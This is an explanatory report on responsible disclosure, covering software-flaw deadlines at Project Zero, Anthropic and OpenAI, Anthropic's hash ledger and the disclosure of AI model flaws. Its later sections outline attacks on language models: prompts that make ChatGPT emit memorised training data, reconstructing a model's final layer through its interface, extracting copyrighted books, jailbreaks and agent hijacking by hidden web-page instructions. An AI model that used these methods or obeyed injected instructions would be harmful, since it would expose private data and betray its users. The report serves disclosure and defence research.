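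Stricter review lowers a, and it also lowers d if researchers stop writing papers they expect managers to refuse. Layoffs and departures lower R. Gnewuch and Ruas mention cost-cutting as a possible reason for the fall they found, and Fortune (2026) reported an analysis in which DeepMind and, to some extent, Meta were losing ground to OpenAI and Anthropic in the competition for talent. Moving staff to products lowers R if they give up research altogether, and d if they don't. Strauss and colleagues think DeepMind's change from a pure research lab into the home of Gemini probably contributed to its decline. They also say it may have held papers back for competitive reasons, but they cite the Financial Times for this, so their paper doesn't independently support the newspaper's account.

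Labs also release research in forms that the count misses, which lowers c. Strauss and colleagues included research posts from OpenAI and Anthropic but left out system cards, the safety reports that companies issue with new models. They did not collect posts from Google's website, so they would miss any result that DeepMind published only there. This could exaggerate the fall at DeepMind, where it was steepest. The count also leaves out social media announcements, such as Levent Alpöge's tweet about the Jacobian conjecture, which had more than 39 million views by 27 July 2026, according to Hammersley.

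Unlike continuing refusals, an embargo lowers the number of papers a lab releases each year only temporarily. Suppose that a lab finishes 200 papers a year at a steady rate and on 1 January starts to hold half of them for six months. In the first year it releases the 100 unaffected papers and 50 of the others, a fall of 25 per cent. In the second year it releases 200 again, because the 50 papers held over from the first year replace the 50 held into the third. If DeepMind's count recovered in 2025, that would suggest a delay, and if it stayed low, refusals or one of the other causes would be more likely. Strauss and colleagues' data stop too early to show which happened.

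The most useful comparison would follow individual researchers. Someone could list the people who held research posts at DeepMind from 2022 through 2025 and count what each released per year. Tracking the same people would remove the effect of layoffs and departures, and including blog posts and system cards would account for the move away from papers. A control group of university researchers working on the same topics would correct for gaps in the database. Any remaining fall would come from review or from researchers spending more time on products.

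The subjects of the papers could help to show whether review or reassignment of staff explains a decline. A review meant to keep research from rivals should mainly reduce papers on how to build better language models, and leave DeepMind's work on weather forecasting, say, almost untouched. If managers were instead moving people to Gemini, the subjects furthest from the product would probably lose staff first, and the number of papers on them would fall most. A six-month embargo should also be visible in the papers themselves, because they would often compare their methods with outdated models.

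A lab could settle the question much more easily by publishing three figures for each year: how many drafts entered review, how many passed, and the median number of days between submission and release.

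## How is responsible disclosure of a security flaw meant to work?

Security researchers who follow responsible disclosure hold back findings too, but they usually decide in advance when the secrecy will end. Most give the vendor (the company or volunteer project responsible for the software) a set number of days to write a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's security researchers all post their rules for flaws they find in other people's software, so outsiders can check whether they follow them. These rules suit ordinary software better than AI models, because a patch often cannot remove a flaw in a model's behaviour.

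### From discovery to publication

The finder first has to confirm that the flaw is real, usually by writing a short program, called a proof of concept, that triggers it. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), a security engineer also reviews each finding before it leaves the company. The finder then sends the vendor a report through a private channel, such as the vendor's security address. The report typically lists the affected versions, describes what an attacker could do and gives steps to reproduce the problem.

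*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes what happens after someone reports a security flaw in curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. Only the reporter and the project's seven-person security team can see a new report, and on average someone replies within an hour. The team then takes hours to days to decide whether the claim is valid. It dismisses most reports and moves ordinary bugs to a public list. For the small fraction that describe a real vulnerability, the team and the reporter agree on a severity (low, medium, high or critical) and develop a first patch together.

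The finder and the vendor agree on a publication date, or the finder sets one in the first message. When the patch is ready, the vendor releases it with an advisory. The advisory usually carries a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue. The finder may wait a few more weeks before publishing the full technical details, to give users time to install the patch.

Publishing details of a flaw can help defenders even after the vendor has fixed it. Even without those details, attackers work out the flaw by studying the patch, according to Project Zero (2019), Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software. Defenders seldom have the resources to do the same, so secrecy hurts them more than it hurts attackers. Published details also let other people check that the patch works.

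### Why there is a deadline, and why it isn't zero

A vendor that controls the publication date can delay a fix as long as it likes, because users who don't know about the flaw can't complain. Google's researchers reported flaws on those terms for over a decade before Project Zero existed. Vendors took more than six months to fix many of the flaws and never fixed some of them.

Project Zero gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and from February 2015 it allowed another 14 days if a patch was nearly ready. By July 2025 it had made 1,927 reports under this arrangement. Vendors fixed 1,629 of the flaws within 90 days and 238 more in the extra 14 days, and Project Zero published the remaining 60 without a patch. Vendors therefore used the extra time to fix 80 per cent of the flaws that had missed the first deadline, which suggests that they were timing their work to the deadline.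 But Project Zero's targets include some of the world's largest software companies, and volunteers may not be able to respond in the same way.

Publishing immediately would put even more pressure on vendors, but it would leave users exposed, since they can do little to protect themselves until a patch exists. Holt (2026), who maintains a small project, argued on the oss-security mailing list that even if AI writes the fix, someone has to test it, and Holt's release process alone takes a few hours. Holt did not ask for 90 days, but thought that "a few would be nice".

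The usual delay between reporting a flaw to the vendor and publishing it has changed several times. In the 1990s many researchers practised full disclosure, publishing everything at once, often because vendors had ignored private reports. In 2000 the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports from finders to vendors, decided to publish flaws after 45 days, whether or not a patch existed. Google founded Project Zero in 2014, and its 90-day deadline became the industry norm.

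Project Zero kept adjusting the rule. In a 2020 trial, it published on day 90 even if the vendor had patched early. In 2021 it switched to "90+30", under which it waited 30 days after a timely patch so that users could install it (Willis, 2021). Willis (2025) described a delay before the patch reaches users, when a vendor has fixed a shared component but the companies that build it into their products have not yet passed the fix on. To help those companies prepare, Project Zero began announcing each report within a week of making it, without giving details of the flaw.

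### The current rules

Project Zero dropped the 30-day wait in November 2026. Under the policy in Silvanovich (2026), *Policy and Disclosure*, it publishes 90 days after the report, whether or not the vendor has fixed the flaw. This deadline shortens to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Project Zero may publish sooner if the vendor asks it to or if someone else has already revealed the details. Flaws that attackers are already using have a seven-day deadline under a separate Google policy. Project Zero may also make rare exceptions for hardware, and once gave chipmakers 216 days to deal with Spectre and Meltdown, two processor design flaws.

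Silvanovich argues that AI has made the 30-day wait pointless, because attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once. AI has also increased the number of flaws Project Zero finds, in some targets from a few a year to several a week, so the team can no longer negotiate with vendors over each one. The new rule needs no negotiation. It also applies regardless of severity, on the grounds that severity affects how much harm a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it.

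Anthropic's rule does depend on severity. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the window from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for all others, for reports sent from 1 January 2027. If the vendor releases a patch sooner, Anthropic aims to share details then. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* lists several adjustments:

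- A vendor that is making progress can ask for 14 more days.
- For a flaw that attackers are already using, the window is seven days, with a possible extension of another seven.
- If a vendor does not reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator, but the publication date stays the same.
- Anthropic may agree a longer timetable for unusually difficult fixes, such as those in critical infrastructure.

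A second time limit covers full technical details, which Anthropic generally withholds for 30 days after a patch. The previous version of the policy also had two time limits. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, called them contradictory in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*. The two limits are compatible if Anthropic publishes a summary first and the full details later, but the policy does not define what the first stage contains.

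The new disclosure deadlines do not apply to findings that no human has reviewed, including those from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects (those whose code anyone may read and reuse). Zorz (2026) notes in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that Anthropic did not say which deadline applies to those findings.

OpenAI's September 2025 policy sets no fixed deadline for disclosure. The company usually publishes only with the vendor's explicit consent. It may publish without consent if, for instance, attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor is unreachable or has not acted with proper diligence, or the public interest requires it. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) calls this approach "developer-friendly" and predicts that AI will find more complex bugs, which may take longer to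 fix.

OpenAI's arrangement is close to the one that Google's researchers gave up because vendors were too slow. The exceptions give OpenAI some leverage over a vendor that does nothing, but a vendor cannot know when OpenAI would use them, and outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI is late.

### One flaw under each rule

Suppose a researcher reports a serious flaw on 1 March 2027 and no attacker is using it yet. The vendor releases a patch on day 20, 21 March. The table also shows what would happen if the vendor never released one.

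| Rule | Patch on 21 March | No patch |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 60 days | 30 April | 30 April |
| Project Zero's former 90+30 rule | 20 April | 30 May |
| Anthropic | First details from 21 March, full details around 20 April | 31 March, or 14 April with an extension |
| OpenAI | When the vendor agrees | No fixed date |

For a vendor this quick, Project Zero's new rule allows ten more days of secrecy than the old one. The old rule gave users 30 days to install a patch, however early it came. Under the new rule, users get an extra day for each day sooner the vendor releases the patch, which gives them 40 days in this example. When the window falls to 30 days in 2028, the same vendor's users will have only ten days.

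A slow vendor does worse under the new rules, since Project Zero would publish the details a month earlier than before and Anthropic two months earlier. Under OpenAI's policy, the details would come out on the same day as the patch if the vendor agreed on 21 March, but a vendor that kept refusing might delay them for years.

### The rediscovery argument

Project Zero and Anthropic both defend shorter windows by pointing to rediscovery, the chance that someone else finds the same flaw while the vendor is still working on it. Suppose that other people find a given flaw at an average rate of λ per day, independently of one another. The chance that nobody finds it in T days is then e^(−λT), so the chance that at least one person does is

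1 − e^(−λT)

This is the same calculation as for a researcher who may be beaten to publication during an embargo, except that time is continuous instead of counted in months. Anthropic reports that rediscovery is becoming more common but gives no rate, so both values of λ in this table are invented.

| λ | 30 days | 45 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (once in 1,000 days on average) | 3% | 4% | 6% | 9% |
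| 0.01 (once in 100 days on average) | 26% | 36% | 45% | 59% |

Cutting the window from 90 days to 30 reduces the chance of rediscovery by 6 percentage points at the lower rate and 33 points at the higher rate. Many of the people who rediscover a flaw will be defenders, who do no harm. If one in five rediscoverers is an attacker, the chance that an attacker finds the flaw at the higher rate is 16 per cent over 90 days and 6 per cent over 30.

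However, users stay exposed until they install a patch, and a shorter window does not by itself produce one. If a vendor needs 60 days whatever the deadline, and the daily rediscovery rate λ is 0.01, a 90-day window leaves a 45 per cent chance that someone else finds the flaw before the patch is ready. A 30-day window makes the flaw public 30 days before the patch is ready. But if the shorter deadline gets the vendor to finish by day 28, the chance of rediscovery before the patch falls to 24 per cent. The argument for short windows therefore depends on vendors speeding up, and λ determines how much a faster patch reduces the risk of rediscovery.

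Some evidence suggests that rediscovery is now common. Garrity found several cases in Anthropic's records where a patch seemed to predate Anthropic's report. In another case, a company named AISLE had found a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. These cases show that searches overlap, but they are too few to estimate λ.

In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) describes posting a public fix for a flaw in a web library and, minutes later, seeing someone probe a live web server for that flaw. Madhavapeddy's own AI agents could also find the flaw when given a rough idea of it. This supports Silvanovich's claim that a patch quickly reveals a flaw, though neither case is independent rediscovery, because the searcher had a hint in both.

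Some people who maintain open-source projects have concluded that secrecy achieves little. Valsorda (2026), who used to lead security for the programming language Go, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that attackers can use their own AI models to find the same flaws, and that the scarce skill is now telling real reports from false ones. Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, pointed to the Linux kernel as one of the projects that had moved to a similar view.

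Holt objected that even if an AI model could find a flaw, nobody may be looking for it. Many people scan large, popular projects, while small ones may get no attention. On this view λ varies greatly between projects, and a window that is dangerously long for the Linux kernel could be too short for a program with one volunteer and few users.

### Anthropic's backlog and its ledger of hashes

Finding flaws has become much faster than fixing them. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws that its Claude models find in open-source software. It gave these totals on 2 November 2026:

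| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The outside firms had checked 1,862 of the 5,087 reports. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly to maintainers, in some cases at the maintainers' request.

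Maintainers had patched about 12 per cent of the reported flaws. By May they had patched 97 of 1,596, or 6 per cent, according to figures relayed in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The share is low partly because many of the reports are recent. Anthropic also misses some patches that vendors release without an advisory.

Maintainers also disagree with some of the reports. In early November, OSS Scanner sent curl a single email listing 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the team accepted five as vulnerabilities, called 36 "just bugs" and found that three were not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed change would have created the vulnerability it described.

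The outside firms confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed, but this is hard to compare with curl's 11 per cent. The firms count a flaw as real even if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, while curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. OSS Scanner's findings had also not been reviewed by a human.

The dashboard also shows a delay before findings are reported, which no disclosure window covers because the clock starts only when Anthropic sends a report. The outside firms had confirmed over 4,000 findings that had not yet gone to maintainers in such a report. Some were duplicates of known bugs, but Anthropic acknowledges that many real ones are waiting because of limited capacity. If rediscovery is as common as the company believes, attackers may find these flaws too, and a 30-day deadline does not get the reports sent any sooner.

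Anthropic publishes a ledger containing a hash of each finding it has not yet revealed, so that outsiders have something to check instead of having to take the company's word. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same document always gives the same string, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. In practice, nobody can recover the document from the string or write a different document that produces the same string.

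For each finding, Anthropic writes a document in a standard format that includes the project's name, a description of the flaw, its severity and the steps to reproduce it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains what it reveals at each stage:

1. Before it tells the maintainer, it publishes only the hash and a date.
2. After it sends the report, it adds the severity ratings and the date of discovery.
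3. When the disclosure window closes, it names the project and the type of flaw and releases the original document.

Anyone can then run the document through the same hash function, SHA-3-512, and compare the result with the ledger. If they match, Anthropic had exactly that text when it published the hash, so it cannot have exaggerated the flaw afterwards or copied it from an advisory someone else published in the meantime. The dates are weaker evidence, because they come from Anthropic's own records and may be earlier than the hash. A cautious reader would use the date of the first saved copy of the ledger that contains the hash.

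The ledger cannot force Anthropic to reveal a finding. The company can mark an entry as withdrawn, for example because the finding duplicates a known issue. If it does this before the reveal, outsiders only ever see the hash and the date. But Anthropic promises never to delete a hash, and anyone with an older copy of the ledger would notice if it did.

In June 2026, Garrity used the ledger to check whether Anthropic was meeting its own 90-day deadline, and counted ten unrevealed findings that were overdue and 168 more that would reach the deadline within a month. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that it still had not made public some serious flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier. It gave the maintainers 30 more days but did not say how many flaws there were.

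### Project Glasswing's confidentiality terms

A contract can also require people to keep a flaw secret. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release generally. The partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan, were to use it to find and fix flaws before attackers got similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners and Anthropic found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month.

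The original terms required partners to keep their findings inside the programme, according to Quartz, citing Reuters and The Wall Street Journal. A bank that found a flaw in widely used software apparently could not warn banks outside the programme. Anthropic changed the terms in May. Partners may now say that they take part, and may share findings, tools and code with regulators, industry groups, open-source maintainers or the public, provided they follow responsible-disclosure norms. Those norms still require them to allow time for a patch.

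An Anthropic spokesperson said the partners themselves had wanted confidentiality because they feared exposing sensitive findings and becoming targets for attackers. This is plausible, since a company with hundreds of unfixed flaws has good reason to keep quiet, but Quartz does not quote any partner who confirms it. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Anthropic that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks. Anthropic had apparently started telling partners about the new terms the week before this letter, so the letter probably did not cause the change, although other critics were already putting pressure on the company.

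### Maintainers' objections to shorter windows

Many maintainers are volunteers, who may be unable to fix twenty flaws by a deadline that would be reasonable for one. Pipping (2026), who maintains the XML library Expat, made this objection on the oss-security list in July, after GNOME, which makes free desktop software for Linux, announced a 30-day deadline. Pipping would "certainly not be amused" by such a deadline, particularly when several cases arrive at nearly the same time.

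Suppose a project can fix three flaws a week and receives 45 on the same day. It will have fixed about 13 by day 30 and 39 by day 90, so a 30-day disclosure window would make 32 unfixed flaws public, compared with 6 for a 90-day window. Anthropic commits to agreeing on a sustainable pace with the maintainer before it sends a large batch, which should help. But a maintainer may also hear from several other finders in the same week, and they don't coordinate with one another.

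GNOME (2026) defended the change by reporting that its maintainers typically fix a flaw within one to three weeks or not at all, so most of the 90 days went unused. Pipping replied that this need not hold for other projects. Coopersmith answered that GNOME was claiming only that few flaws still open on day 30 get fixed by day 90, not that most flaws get fixed within 30 days. If that is right, a longer window mostly delays publishing flaws that the maintainer was never going to fix. Even so, GNOME rejected immediate disclosure as unkind to its maintainers.

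Anthropic's figures are only limited evidence that 30 days is long enough to patch a serious flaw. In May, Anthropic reported that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch. But maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported by then, so the average leaves out those that take longer to fix. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to design patches.

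Vendors also warned Project Zero that a very short deadline could make them fix the flaws it reported before worse ones that had no deadline. Some thought that vendors with no hope of meeting the deadline might stop trying. Project Zero partly accepted these arguments, and Silvanovich gives them as the reason for shortening the deadline in stages.

The security group for CPAN, the main archive of code for the programming language Perl, went further than any of these organisations and cut its default disclosure deadline from 28 days to 14. CPANSec acknowledges that some authors disliked the change, but argues that immediate publication would be unfair to volunteers and a long delay would be unfair to users, because attackers may already know about the flaw. The deadline is only a recommendation, and authors can ask for more time. This helps a volunteer with a difficult bug, but removes some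 of the pressure to fix flaws quickly.

Some overloaded maintainers want less secrecy. Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, and it keeps only high and critical ones private. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) explains that the key maintainers had almost as much work as they could handle and hoped outsiders would help assess reports and check fixes. He concedes that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit minor flaws. Curl dealt with 30 of the 41 OSS Scanner reports that described real problems within a fortnight. Stenberg complained that the reports were too long and that bugs were too readily labelled vulnerabilities, and he may reconsider taking part if future reports are as trivial.

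Finders could do more of the checking themselves before they report anything. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. Checking spares maintainers a great deal of effort, but it delays the report, and maintainers cannot start on a patch until they receive it.

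## Does responsible disclosure work for flaws in AI models?

Responsible disclosure works for some flaws in AI products, mainly those a company can fix by changing the software around the model. It works less well for flaws in the model's own behaviour, such as repeating private text from its training data. A company can often make these flaws harder to exploit but can seldom remove them, so a researcher who agrees to stay silent until there is a fix may have to stay silent indefinitely.

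### Why model flaws are harder to fix

When a program has a bug, a programmer can find the faulty lines and rewrite them. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of parameters, called weights, that training adjusts together, so there is usually no faulty part to replace. The company can train the model to refuse certain requests or add a filter that blocks certain outputs. Either way, text the model has memorised stays in the weights, and a differently worded request may still get the model to produce it.

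It is also hard to tell whether a fix has worked. Models usually choose each word partly at random, so an attack may fail many times and then succeed. Suppose that an attack works on 2 per cent of attempts, an invented figure, and the company makes a change that has no effect. If it then tries the attack 50 times, the chance that every attempt fails anyway is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%

The company would need 149 failures in a row to bring this below 5 per cent.

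The same weakness often affects several companies' models. When many products share a faulty software library, its maintainers can write one patch for all of them. But rival labs train their models separately, so each has to find its own fix, and a researcher who waits for all of them is held up by the slowest. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic asks finders to report separately to every organisation affected.

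Model flaws are in one respect easier to deal with than software bugs, because labs run most of their models on their own servers. A change reaches all users at once, and nobody needs extra weeks to install it. Users who know about a flaw can also sometimes protect themselves before there is a fix. For example, a hospital that learns that models can leak their training data can decide not to train one on patient records. The case for early publication is therefore stronger for some model flaws than for most software bugs.

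### Is a harmful answer a vulnerability?

Companies disagree about which model flaws to treat as vulnerabilities. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. It found that 36 per cent had no public channel for reporting flaws and only 18 per cent mentioned AI-specific flaws.

Many of the disputes are about jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Prompt injection is a different attack, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email so that another person's AI assistant reads and obeys them. Piao and colleagues counted how often companies' policies accepted or excluded each type of flaw:

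| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the model through its public interface | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| False statements (hallucination) | 1 | 6 |

Companies almost always accept reports of attacks that could steal their model, but they are much less willing to accept reports about what the model tells people.

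Google justifies these exclusions by saying that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that a complete defence may be infeasible. Meta says that some flaws cannot be reproduced consistently, and OpenAI says that some "cannot be fixed directly". Google's first reason is reasonable when the only possible victim is another Google user, but a jailbreak may also harm a stranger, for example if the model helps someone plan an attack. OpenAI's reason justifies not paying for repeated reports of the same weakness, but a flaw can do just as much harm if it cannot be fixed.

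Some exclusions are easy to defend. For example, a jailbreak that makes a chatbot swear doesn't expose anyone's data or give anyone control of a computer. But when Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 recorded AI incidents, they found that most involved unsafe content, which many of the policies exclude.

### Two flaws that Google researchers reported to OpenAI

In July 2023 researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities found that they could make ChatGPT reproduce its training data. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes a kind of prompt that made the model stop behaving like an assistant and produce ordinary web text, some of it memorised. The researchers compared the output with nine terabytes of public web text and recovered more than ten thousand memorised examples for about $200.

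In earlier tests, the same model had seemed to memorise almost nothing. Under Nasr and colleagues' attack, it produced training data 150 times as often as when it behaved normally. They concluded that training it to be a helpful assistant had hidden the memorised text without removing it.

The researchers found the flaw on 11 July, told OpenAI on 30 August, and allowed 90 days before publishing. They also shared their findings with the developers of the other models in the study, although the attack on ChatGPT did not seem to work on other commercial models. In early August, before OpenAI received the report, several other people had noticed the same odd behaviour and at least one had posted about it on Twitter, but they did not realise that the text ChatGPT produced was training data.

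OpenAI seems to have eventually blocked this attack. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that it worked on "earlier versions of ChatGPT".

The next case concerned the model itself instead of its training data. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the final layer of two older OpenAI models for under $20, using only the interface available to paying customers. This layer turns the model's internal calculations into a score for each possible next word. It is a small part of the model, but its dimensions reveal the model's width, which is a clue to the total size that labs usually keep secret.

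Nine of the fourteen authors worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI. They asked OpenAI for permission before extracting anything, checked the results with the company, and then deleted the data. They also told every other provider they knew to be vulnerable, including Google, whose PaLM-2 model had the same weakness. OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive, and the researchers published after these defences were in place.

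This flaw was easier to deal with because it was in the interface, which is ordinary software. Even so, the possible defences had drawbacks. One defence was to remove a setting that lets customers make chosen words more or less likely, but some customers use it for legitimate purposes.

The paper gives the widths of three older models but omits the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo at OpenAI's request. The researchers also chose not to extract the full final layer of the newer models, an ordinary precaution to keep the weights secure. Omitting the width is harder to classify, because the number might help an attacker a little but would also interest competitors. The omission kept it from the public and from OpenAI's other rivals, but the researchers from Google had already seen it.

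Google let both papers appear, although the Financial Times later reported that DeepMind had blocked another paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT.

### A deadline that passed without a fix

Labs have not solved the problem of memorised text since then. In August 2025 Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford and Yale found that commercial models could reproduce long stretches of copyrighted books. In single runs they recovered about 96 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 77 per cent from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70 per cent from xAI's Grok 3 and 4 per cent from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They used different settings for each model, so the figures cannot be used to rank the models fairly, and most of their experiments with other books recovered 10 per cent or less.

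They reported their findings to all four companies on 9 September and said they would publish after 90 days. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By 29 November Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat app, though it may just have been replacing an old model. On 9 December the method still worked on some of the systems, and the researchers went ahead with publication. They released complete outputs only for *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, which are out of copyright.

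If the researchers had agreed to wait for a fix, they might still not have published. The companies also had a legal reason, unrelated to protecting users, to prefer silence. In two American lawsuits over AI training, the judges had noted that the plaintiffs lacked convincing evidence that the models could reproduce their books. This research showed that such evidence could be obtained, at least for some books and models.

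### What labs offer people who report flaws

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all run bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Google had paid more than $430,000 for reports of flaws in its AI products by October 2025, when it launched a separate programme for those products. The top basic reward is $20,000, for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Bonuses can raise it to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

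Google does not pay for reports of jailbreaks and asks people to submit them through a function in the product. It argues that a reward programme is the wrong way to deal with content problems. Google (2023) had already excluded jailbreaks in a user's own session from rewards.

The public Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March covers some risks that fall outside its older security programme. OpenAI pays for three main kinds of report:

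- an AI agent that takes harmful actions, for example because an attacker's text has hijacked it
- a leak of the company's proprietary information, including information about how its models reason
- a way around account restrictions or checks against automated use

A hijacking attack qualifies under OpenAI's rules only if it works at least half the time. This keeps OpenAI from spending time on flukes, but the threshold is high. A malicious web page that hijacked one in ten visiting agents would not qualify, yet it would hijack about 100 of every 1,000 agents that visited.

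Jailbreaks are out of scope here too. OpenAI may make exceptions for other flaws that lead directly to user harm, if there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Researchers are therefore more likely to be paid for flaws that somebody knows how to fix. OpenAI (2025) also keeps jailbreaks out of the public CVE catalogue, and generally leaves out flaws on its own servers.

OpenAI pays for some jailbreaks through private programmes. In July, it doubled the reward in its biology programme to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards on a whole set of dangerous questions (OpenAI, 2026). Participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. In the version that opened in April, one prompt had to get answers to five questions, and the agreement covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*,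 2026).

Anthropic likewise excludes jailbreaks from its main bug bounty but invites people to report them by email. It also runs a bounty for flaws in its classifiers, the filters that screen its models' inputs and outputs. A public form takes reports of universal jailbreaks that elicit information about biological threats.

In its bug bounty rules of May 2026, Anthropic states that it fully supports researchers' right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing. But the same rules bar researchers from revealing anything about a flaw, even that it exists, until Anthropic gives written permission. The rules set no deadline for that permission, although Anthropic gives other vendors a fixed deadline. The difference would be easier to justify for model flaws, which can take longer to fix, but these rules cover Anthropic's infrastructure and code, where ordinary patches work.

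### Safe harbour for researchers

Testing a model for dangerous answers can break the company's terms of service, which forbid people to ask for them. A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and within stated rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) called for both protections after companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. It also described researchers who chose milder topics or shared sensitive results only with close contacts, because they were unsure how companies would react. This evidence comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, so it does not show how common such caution is.

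If a company promises not to ban researchers, malicious users can claim to be researchers. But if the company alone decides who is genuine, it can favour researchers who are friendly to it. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggested that companies let trusted universities or non-profit organisations decide who gets protected accounts. Failing that, companies should give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

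Companies have begun to protect researchers who report AI flaws, but Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. Piao and colleagues found a safe-harbour clause in 67 per cent of the policies that mentioned AI flaws, compared with 18 per cent of the others, but these clauses can be narrow. Anthropic promises to take no legal action against researchers who, in its "sole determination", have made a good-faith effort to follow its disclosure policy, but it doesn't promise to leave their accounts open. The policy also excludes adversarial testing of models, so it is unclear whether someone who jailbreaks Claude and emails a report, as Anthropic invites people to do, would be protected.

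In January HackerOne (2026), the company that hosts Anthropic's bug bounty, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that other organisations can adopt. CyberScoop reports that it builds partly on the US Justice Department's decision four years earlier to stop seeking criminal charges over good-faith security research. That decision does not stop companies from suing researchers or closing their accounts, so researchers still depend on companies to adopt the standard.

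### FLARE-AI, a shared reporting form

Researchers also need to know where to send a report. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre and others criticised flaw reporting as neither streamlined nor compatible between organisations. They counted unsafe and otherwise undesirable behaviour as flaws, as well as security holes. In *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues adopted this definition and built a form that can send one report to many recipients. They first compared 12 existing systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

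This table shows six of the systems alongside FLARE-AI. CERT/CC is the CERT Coordination Center, MITRE ATLAS collects attacks on AI systems, and the AI Incident Database records harms already reported in the news.

| System | Covers | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | Anthropic | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google AI programme | Google | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
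| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | OpenAI | 4 | 7 | No |
| CERT/CC | Any system | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any system | 15 | 53 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Any system | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| FLARE-AI | Any system | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

The companies' own forms are short, which encourages people to report flaws, but they often leave out details engineers need. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they want to know the model's version and whether the reporter used it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box.

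FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form stops and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise the answers determine which further questions appear. The reporter can download the finished report and send it personally, or pick recipients from a list of dozens of developers, public agencies and databases. By default, FLARE-AI stores nothing on its server. The report is machine-readable, so recipients can sort it automatically and convert it for their own systems.

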